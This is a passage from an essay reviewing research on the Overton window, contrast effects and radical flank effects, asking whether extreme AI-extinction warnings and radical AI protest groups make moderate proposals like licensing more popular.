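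By analogy, a wildly extreme proposal should help a moderate one more than a slightly extreme one would. But with opinions, the listener's own position also matters. Sherif, Hovland and O. J. Harvey played a speech mildly in favour of legal alcohol to people in Oklahoma, which still had Prohibition. People with similar views thought the speech was closer to their own position than it was, while firm prohibitionists thought it favoured alcohol more strongly than it did. Sherif and Hovland concluded that people with strong convictions reject a wide range of positions and make few distinctions among them. If so, someone who objects to any regulation of AI will not become more favourable to licensing merely because someone else wants a ban. The popular version of the Overton theory should work best on people who have no firm view.

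The result can also depend on whether an experimenter asks about a group or an individual. In 1992 Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reported that reminding German students of a disgraced politician lowered their trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in particular politicians. The students included him when they judged politicians as a group, but compared other politicians with him when they judged them individually. By the same reasoning, a theorist who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone could make people who worry about AI look worse as a group while making one of them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, look more sensible.

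### Parducci's range-frequency model

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula that predicts contrast. He thought that people judge a thing partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest examples they have in mind, and partly by its rank among those examples. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write the model as

*J* = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

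*J* is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. *R* is the place in the range, calculated as the distance from the lowest example divided by the distance from lowest to highest. *F* is the place in the ranking, calculated as the number of lower examples divided by one less than the total number of examples. The weight *w* is 1 for someone who attends only to the range and 0 for someone who attends only to rank.

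Suppose *w* is 0.5 and people have heard of three AI policies. On a scale of strictness, no rules is at 0, making companies disclose the dangers of their models is at 3, and licensing is at 6. Licensing is at the top of both the range and the ranking, so people give it the maximum strictness score of 1.0. Then a campaigner proposes a global ban, at 10. Licensing is now six tenths of the way up the range and ranks above two of the three other policies, so its score falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.667, or about 0.63.

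| Policy | Strictness | Judged without the ban | Judged with the ban | Judged with the ban and a rival extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Disclosure | 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Licensing | 6 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Global ban | 10 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Voters' own preferences haven't changed, but disclosure, which used to look exactly central, now looks rather lax. The proposed ban therefore helps people who want licensing at the expense of those who want disclosure. The last column shows how opponents could respond by adding a proposal at −4, such as a law against ever regulating AI. This puts disclosure back in the centre and undoes part of the gain for licensing.

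The formula also includes every proposal, however silly. If the ban were at 100 instead of 10, licensing would score 0.36 and look laxer than average. People would presumably stop treating a proposal that extreme as part of the range. The formula doesn't allow for assimilation either, so it can describe how contrast works but cannot predict whether contrast will occur.

Psychologists have good evidence that the model describes how people judge simple quantities. Tripp and Brown gave students 69 payments in tokens, which added up to the same total for each student. Students whose payments were mostly near the top of the range rated them 4.49 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.77 for students whose payments were mostly near the bottom. Parducci's formula best fit the ratings of 21 of the 37 students analyzed. Of the rest, eight seemed to judge by range alone and eight by rank alone.

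People may also settle on a scale quickly. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had 27 people sort a series of 30 numbers into five classes. The average number in each class was much the same after five numbers as after all 30. If people form their ideas of strict and lax policies as quickly, a ban proposed late in a debate will do less to make licensing look moderate than one proposed at the start.

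### Simonovits's experiments

Gabor Simonovits's *Centrist by Comparison* (2017) is the most direct test of the popular Overton claim, and its epigraph is a line from the Daily Kos post. Simonovits ran six survey experiments in three studies. The polling company YouGov supplied the respondents for one study. He also recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and these respondents were more liberal than Americans in general.

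All participants in the experiments saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative policy on the same issue. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side, and in the last study some saw extreme policies on both sides. Participants placed the policies on an ideological scale and ranked them. Adding an extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that moderate policy rose.

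In the first two studies, respondents also placed their own views on the same scale. Simonovits found no evidence that seeing an extreme policy changed those views. Support for the moderate policy can still rise, because people choose the policy that seems nearest to their own position. Suppose a woman puts herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). She puts the moderate liberal policy at 3 and the moderate conservative one at 6.5, so she prefers the conservative policy, which is 1.5 points from her while the liberal one is 2 points away. After she sees an extreme liberal policy, she moves the moderate liberal one to 3.8. She is still at 5, but the moderate liberal policy is now only 1.2 points away, so she switches to it.

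This supports the Daily Kos author and is a problem for Lehman, who insists that moving the window always involves persuasion. But the support is fragile, because the woman in the example has learned nothing new about either policy. She has only changed her mind about how liberal one of them is. If she cares about what licensing would do rather than where it sits on the scale, she has no reason to switch. She was also choosing between two moderate policies, whereas legislators often choose between a bill and doing nothing.

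There are further reasons for caution about applying the result to politics. Simonovits ran several small studies instead of one large one, to make sure that the result did not depend on one issue or sample, and the size of the effect varied between samples. He compares his extreme policies to "weak frames", passing cues that other researchers had found to have little effect on attitudes. In his surveys, nobody argued for or against the extreme policy. In an actual campaign, opponents of licensing would try to produce assimilation by saying that it was the first step towards a ban.

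### Extreme candidates

Extreme candidates can also make moderate ones look more central. *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler?*, by Austin Horng-En Wang and Fang-Yu Chen, reports survey experiments in the United States and Taiwan on what happens when a radical enters an election. The usual worry is that the radical takes votes from the moderate on the same side. Wang and Chen expected that the radical would also make that moderate look more moderate to voters, and both experiments supported this. The moderate can therefore gain votes from the centre while losing others to the radical, and which effect is larger will depend on the election.

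Whoever makes the extreme proposal usually loses support. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in several countries in which extreme candidates lost 16 percentage points of support on average. Voters punished extreme positions and extreme language separately, and they punished candidates of their own party as well as opponents. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that the penalty is smaller for a far-right party that others treat as normal, because moderate voters then doubt that it means what it proposes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an extreme proposal as a foil, because voters who take the proposal seriously punish whoever makes it, and if they don't take it seriously, it may not widen the range of acceptable positions.

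The advantage may also fade as voters gain experience. *Does Party Polarization Affect the Electoral Prospects of a New Centrist Candidate?* (2022) describes laboratory elections with 264 participants in groups of 11. Participants earned more money the closer the winning policy was to a position assigned to them. After eight elections between a left and a right candidate, a centrist joined for eight more. The centrist began with 36.3 per cent of the vote where the two rivals were far apart and 25.3 per cent where they were closer together. Over the last four elections, the figures were 36.9 and 31.8 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

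Because their points and payments were assigned, these voters could not misjudge who was moderate, so the experiment does not test Parducci's model. The experimenter thinks that the distance between the rivals made the centrist an obvious candidate to rally behind, and that voters facing closer rivals learned to rally behind the centrist after a few defeats. The experiment shows that a middle position can gain from extreme neighbours for reasons unrelated to how moderate it looks, and that a single election or survey can exaggerate the gain.

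### Cameras, anchors and a trip to the zoo

People who defend the popular Overton claim often borrow evidence from marketing. Slow Boring likens the claim to drink sizes at the cinema, where an absurdly big "large" makes the medium seem a plausible choice. Researchers call this the compromise effect. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a camera for $170 or a better one for $240, and half chose each. When they added a third camera for $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 model, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive.

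This could happen without the middle camera looking any cheaper, because a buyer who knows little about cameras can easily justify avoiding both the worst and the most expensive. A voter who knows little about AI policy may reason the same way, so the compromise effect could help licensing even if nobody's sense of what is strict had changed. But every camera was actually for sale, whereas a voter who thinks no government would ever enact a global ban is choosing only between licensing and disclosure, so licensing is no longer the middle option.

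Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, which makes it look like the opposite of contrast. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent after it stopped at 65.

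Contrast may help to cause anchoring. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) uses the example of someone guessing the weight of a giraffe. A guess of 1,000 pounds might seem reasonable on its own, but it may seem far too large after the person has considered 15 pounds. People dislike giving extreme answers when they are unsure, so they stop at a lower number. An extreme number can therefore shift a person's impression of other numbers away from it and, as a result, pull their estimate towards it.

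Brandt, Evans and Crawford (2015), in *The unthinking or confident extremist?*, found that people with extreme political views were more likely than moderates to reject an anchor the experimenters gave them. Like Sherif and Hovland's work, this suggests that extreme numbers influence people without strong opinions the most.

The third technique people cite is the door-in-the-face request, in which someone asks for a great deal, accepts a refusal, and then asks for less. When Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested it in 1975, 17 per cent of students agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. The researchers first asked other students to counsel an offender for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, and half then agreed to the zoo trip. In 2021 Oliver Genschow and his colleagues repeated the procedure in Germany with more than 400 people, and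 the technique worked again.

Cialdini's comparison groups suggest that the campaigner's large request would not help the professor's smaller one. In one group, the experimenter described both favours before asking whether the student would do either, and 25 per cent agreed to the smaller one, the zoo trip. Hearing about the larger favour made little difference. In a second experiment, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. Only about a tenth of those students agreed to the small request, compared with about a third of students who heard it alone. The groups had only about 20 people each, so the drop may have been due to chance. But the results fit Cialdini's explanation that people feel obliged to return a concession, and a professor who asks for licensing after a campaigner has asked for a ban has not conceded anything.

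### Does 95 per cent make 10 per cent sound moderate?

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people find a 10 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction from AI more moderate after hearing someone else say 95 per cent.

Parducci's formula makes a prediction only if one knows how people space out probabilities. Suppose someone has heard estimates of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, so that 10 per cent scores 1.0. If they then hear 95 per cent and *w* is 0.5, the score of 10 per cent falls to 0.39, below the middle of the scale. But if they think in factors of ten, so that the step from 1 to 10 per cent seems as large as the step from 0.1 to 1, the score falls only to 0.67, and 10 per cent still sounds high.

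The closest experiments use a computer game with exploding devices. In *Context dependency in risky decision making*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2021) had 303 students guide a character past two kinds of device. One kind exploded 33 per cent of the time for all players. The other exploded 20 per cent of the time for some players and 46.7 per cent for the rest. Players could take a protected path, or an unprotected one where they would win a coin but lose 250 points if the device exploded.

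Players who had seen the rates as numbers took the unprotected path past the 33 per cent device 58 per cent of the time when their other device was safer, and 69 per cent of the time when it was more dangerous. This contrast effect is irrational, since the other device had no bearing on the first. Yet when players estimated the chance of an explosion on a scale from 0 to 100, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 42 and 43 per cent. In a second study, Park and colleagues asked for verbal ratings instead, and players then rated the 33 per cent device as less likely to explode when the other device was more dangerous.

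Park and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people learned that women had a 12 per cent risk of a disease. How vulnerable people thought women were depended on whether the risk for men was 4 or 20 per cent. In both cases, context changed how people perceived an unchanged probability. Similarly, Simonovits's respondents judged the policies differently without changing their own views.

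A campaigner for licensing wants the policy to look moderate, but someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10 per cent does not want that risk to look moderate. Contrast with an estimate of 95 per cent might make the person who says 10 per cent seem calmer and more credible. It might also make a 10 per cent chance of extinction seem like less of a problem, just as the players in the game were more willing to walk past the bomb.

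Anchoring would work in the other direction and raise the listener's estimate. Estimates of extinction risk are certainly easy to change. Forecasting researchers asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

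The examples may have anchored people to tiny probabilities, or the percentage format may have anchored the first answers to whole numbers between 1 and 99. The "1 in X" format probably doesn't simply make dangers feel small, because in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who saw only a number rated a risk as higher when it was a frequency than when it was the equivalent percentage. Whatever the cause, many members of the public apparently have no settled estimate, so hearing 95 per cent could greatly change the number they give without changing much else that they think.

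People with settled views respond differently. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and skilled general forecasters argue about such risks for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much. The participants exchanged reasons as well as numbers, so if extreme estimates alone could shift informed people, there should have been some sign of it.

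A listener can also reasonably respond to an estimate of 95 per cent, because it may be evidence. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is 1 per cent and trusts each of two experts as much as herself. One reasonable way to combine estimates is to take the geometric mean of the odds. If she hears only the expert who says 10 per cent, her odds go from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 30, or 3 per cent. If she also hears the expert who says 95 per cent, they rise to about 1 to 3.6, or 22 per cent, so 10 per cent now seems too optimistic to her.

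But if she finds 95 per cent absurd, she may decide that people who study the subject judge it poorly, and ignore both experts. The higher estimate should then be more likely to discredit the lower one if she associates the two speakers closely. She could easily dismiss two members of the same campaign together, but that would be harder if one speaker were a Nobel prizewinner who had publicly disagreed with the campaign.

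An inexpensive experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show randomly chosen people an expert's estimate of 10 per cent, either alone or with a second expert's 95 per cent, and would vary whether the two experts belonged to the same organisation. They would need to ask respondents how reasonable the first expert seemed, how worried they were, and what their own estimate was, because the contrast could make the first expert seem more reasonable while lowering respondents' worry and their own estimates.

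## Do radical groups win support for moderate ones?

The public judges a movement's groups as well as its proposals, and often knows more about a group's tactics than its demands. A movement's radical flank consists of the groups whose demands or tactics are more extreme than the rest. A positive radical flank effect occurs when the flank raises support for the moderate groups, and a negative one occurs when it lowers that support. These are the contrast and assimilation effects described earlier, applied to groups instead of policies.

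The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" while studying the American civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022) says he examined donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, he found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP as other groups became more radical, and that the expected white backlash did not occur. Its summary counts Martin Luther King's organisation among the radicals. *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, language and tactics, so a group can come to count as moderate without changing.

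Donations to moderate groups are good evidence of support, because they cost the donor something, but they cannot show that radical groups caused that support. News of police attacking peaceful marchers, for example, could have led some people to donate to moderate groups and others to turn to more radical ones.

### Tactics and demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate in both respects.

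The first experiment, with 1,116 people, concerned animal rights. The first group's moderate demand was better conditions on factory farms, and its radical demand was that people stop eating animals altogether. Its moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, while its radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people, a climate group's moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and its radical demand was to end all use of them within one year. Its radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

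Average support for the second, moderate group was as follows:

| Version of the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Radical demands had no significant effect on support in either experiment. They made people identify more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment.

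A forecast that AI will kill everyone, or a demand for a worldwide ban, is much more like a radical agenda than a radical tactic such as throwing stones. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that extreme warnings help moderate groups. They also suggest that extreme demands hurt the groups that make them. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands reduced support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics reduced it from 3.94 to 2.99.

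Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because people judge groups more by what they do than by what they say, and because groups word their mission statements carefully. But the tactics in the study also differed more than the demands did. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the climate group's radical tactics 46 points more radical than its moderate tactics, and its radical demands only 26 points more radical than its moderate demands. The estimated effect of radical demands is also imprecise. They raised support for the moderate climate group by about half a point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so a small benefit remains possible.

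Simonovits did find that an extreme policy raised support for a moderate one. The two results are compatible because he asked people to choose between policies, while Simpson and colleagues asked people what they thought of a group. A campaign for a ban on advanced AI might make licensing seem more moderate without improving anyone's opinion of the organisation that proposes it.

Even the effect of radical tactics was small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one from the comparison group about 54 per cent of the time. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

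Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues believe this is why those participants supported the group more. But they measured these feelings without manipulating them, so they admit that participants may instead have identified with the group because they supported it.

Simpson and colleagues also warn that their method made the difference between the two groups obvious, because participants read about both within minutes. Someone who reads about a violent protest in March and a moderate group in June may remember only that the movement is violent. Political opponents can also try to convince the public that the two groups are really one. The researchers expect that this would weaken the benefit to the moderates and might turn it into a loss.

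### Other experiments

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found a larger effect in Britain than in the United States. In both studies, people read an invented newspaper article about two groups. The radicals differed from the moderates only in tactics, so neither study tested radical demands.

The 485 British participants read about a dispute over vegetarian food at a university. Support for a peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. But participants saw the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, so contrast can't be the whole explanation.

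In the American study, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily be chance, although people sympathetic to environmentalism did support it significantly more. Support for the violent group was lower beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). In this study, unlike the other, readers learned that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have made it harder to think of them separately.

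Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 0.35, so the result is hard to reconcile with the large British effect but compatible with the small one that Simpson and colleagues reported.

A much larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, also found no benefit. It surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Support for the activists fell as the protests became more extreme, and the experiment found no sign that extreme tactics made participants more favourable to a moderate climate group.

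Joly, Wagner and Carstens asked 1,698 people in Germany to read a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry (*Worth the Risk?*, 2025). The protesters stood in a park in one version and blocked the street in the others. Blocking the street reduced support for the protesters' actions from 8.0 to less than 6 on an 11-point scale. It changed neither support for their demands nor feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate group. However, the volunteers leaned left and two thirds were men, and years of news about road blockades had probably given them firm opinions already. Almost a quarter of those who read about the protest in the park later said the protesters had blocked a street.

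According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 research review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones and sometimes harm them, and that harm seems more likely when the radicals are violent. Yet Simpson and colleagues, and Dasch and colleagues in Britain, found that moderate groups benefited from radical tactics that included violence. However, readers of an invented article have no reason to fear for their own safety, and no politician is telling them that the radical and moderate groups are the same.

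### When moderates criticise the radicals

Moderates can try to make clear how they differ from radicals. *They're going too far* tested this on 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group when that group distanced itself from the radicals, but not when it endorsed what they had done. People who saw the moderates distance themselves thought them less radical and identified with them more.

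In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained support without commenting on the radicals, so criticizing them may not always be necessary. But the Austrian result is a problem for any movement that wants its groups to appear united, because moderates who praise the radicals' courage may lose the advantage the radicals were supposed to bring them.

### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

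Experiments can show what caused a change, but participants usually read about imaginary groups once and then say what they would do. Surveys taken before and after a real protest measure responses to actual events, but make it harder to tell what caused a change. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had learned the dates in advance, so it had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

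Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The protests coincided with COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which could have caused the rise by itself. But Social Change Lab found that support had grown more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among those people than among others. If news about the conference had caused the whole pattern, one would expect support for the policies to have grown more among them too.

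This is a reasonable argument, but it does not show that the motorway protests caused all the growth in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point increase in support. The measure of awareness was also poor. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers wrote that around 60 per cent of respondents had claimed to know a fictional organisation included as a check.

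The first survey may have influenced the second, because it asked about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth together, which invited people to compare them. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also led the American experiments, so the study is not a wholly independent confirmation of them.

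The French experiment is stronger evidence than the Just Stop Oil survey on whether extreme protest *causes* people to support moderates, because it randomly assigned which protest each participant read about. The survey is better evidence about famous groups that people have been hearing about for months. Together, the studies suggest that radical tactics sometimes give moderate groups a small benefit, but one too unreliable to plan a campaign around.

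### Support for the cause

A moderate group can become more popular without its policies gaining support. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics did not change support for climate policies or people's intention to eat less meat. Social Change Lab saw hints of polarisation after the motorway protests. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth seemed to turn slightly against climate policies, while its admirers moved the other way.

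Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. In the French experiment, it reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a British experiment by Jarren Nylund and his colleagues in which 511 people read about a peaceful rally or about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. Those who read about the blockade liked the activists less but became more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act. The French sample was about 16 times larger, which is a reason to trust its result more, but the effect may differ between the two countries.

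People do not reliably report how protest affects them. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 per cent of respondents said that disruptive protest reduced their support for action on climate change, and 13 per cent said that it increased it. Yet in an experiment, respondents who were reminded of such protests held the same beliefs about climate change as other respondents. Many people may say that a protest reduced their support in order to express disapproval of it.

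The damage from disruptive protest can also be temporary. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports a short-term backlash against disruptive animal rights protests, but cites later research by the same group suggesting that such backlashes fade. Most protest may have little lasting effect in either direction. A study of American movements summarised in The Living Library's *Social movements and public opinion in the United States* found that protests had practically no effect on opinion or voting, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death.

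### AI protest groups

These studies concern food, animals and the climate, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Groups campaigning on AI range from those that want testing rules to those that want a complete halt. Encode, which was started by young people, co-sponsored the vetoed California bill on catastrophic risk, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities. PauseAI wants a moratorium on more advanced systems. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

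PauseAI's demands are radical, but its tactics are moderate. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people attended its rally in London on 21 November. Two weeks later, hundreds marched through the city with Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Marches were the moderate tactic in the American experiments, so PauseAI belongs in the second row of the table, where the moderate group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

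Some activists want to go further. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates see in the danger and their willingness to take drastic measures. The research on radical flanks is a poor reason to close that gap by taking more drastic measures. Violence would be wrong even if it helped moderate groups, and the evidence that it would help them is weak.

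Another obstacle is that few people know these groups. Social Change Lab thinks the benefit to moderates may be greatest in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. In its second survey, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Even if the true figure was much lower, it was surely far higher than Stop AI's would be. Friends of the Earth had also been famous for decades, whereas voters who have never heard of Encode cannot come to like it more by comparing it with a radical group.

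AI groups also often make moderate and radical demands together. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes a protest that called for both a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress. PauseAI has campaigned for a moratorium, but also over whether Google DeepMind kept its promises about safety testing. Even separate organisations can be hard to tell apart. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argues that the actions of PauseAI and PauseAI US will always reflect on each other because of their names, whatever disclaimers they issue. Opponents have reason to encourage the confusion. When David Sacks refers to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he groups moderates with radicals, which Simpson and colleagues expected would cancel the benefit to moderates.

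PauseAI, however, says that politicians hear good arguments about existential risk but have no voters who care about it. It wants to provide those voters rather than rely on making other groups look moderate. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI's strategy is closer to Lehman's idea of the Overton window than to the popular one, because it requires persuading people. The group had raised only about $600,000 since 2023, and Gates (2026), who founded one such group, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that these groups are badly underfunded.

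AI groups have been quick to distance themselves from violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that PauseAI did so again, calling violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", after an attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server.

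People who sincerely oppose violence can easily condemn it, but they may find it harder to distance themselves honestly from a radical demand. A campaigner for licensing who thinks a ban would be a mistake can truthfully say so, and might gain support as a result. But some people campaign for licensing only because they think a ban is unattainable, and they would have to criticise a policy they privately prefer.

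## Do warnings of extinction change what the public believes and wants?

An extreme warning might also move opinion in the way Lehman describes, by persuading people. But someone persuaded that AI could kill everyone may still care more about rent and never write to a politician. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues.

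### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

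Extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3 per cent of the range, and it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance even if headlines had no effect.

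The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. People who gave higher ratings had therefore become more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they didn't necessarily expect one. The earlier studies also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the main article gives no results for either. The article is good evidence that headlines change beliefs a little, but it doesn't show whether they change what people want.

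### Are people distracted from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the distraction argument. If that argument is right about the public, the extinction headlines should have lowered concern about bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the headlines affected views of these present harms.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
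|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

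Only one of the seven results suggests that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, perhaps because of a contrast effect in which almost anything seems minor beside the end of the world. This result did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Overall, reading about extinction seems to have left concern about present harms unchanged or raised it slightly.

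*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes this result and points out that Hoes referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. Any bias she had was therefore against the people her findings help.

The experiments do not settle the whole dispute. A person filling in a rating scale can be very worried about everything, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues examined is largely about executives and lawmakers, who could be distracted even if newspaper readers were not. The results count against the claim that warnings of extinction make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but critics who say that these warnings distract Congress from bias need evidence about Congress.

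### Longer arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll about the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. People gave an estimate, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave an estimate again. About 65 per cent did not change their answer, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent.

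One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. It was poor at raising estimates of the danger, but two of the real arguments were worse. The worst was the argument from expert opinion, that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. A reader of the post suggested that people had anchored on this number and lowered their estimates, which beforehand had averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. If so, a sober expert warning made people less worried about extinction.

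In an earlier round with 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy", but the earlier round may be closer to ordinary reading than the main poll, because newspapers often print a sceptic's reply beside a warning.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They were mainly studying whether describing AI in human terms affected readers' opinions (it hardly did), and included these excerpts to check that reading could change opinions at all. After reading them, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried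 about humans losing control of AI, perhaps because the questions on that subject differed before and after the reading.

The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for moderate campaigners, many of whom want governments to require tests. A reader who concludes that AI is dangerous and that tests don't work has less reason to support requiring them, and more reason to support a ban or to give up.

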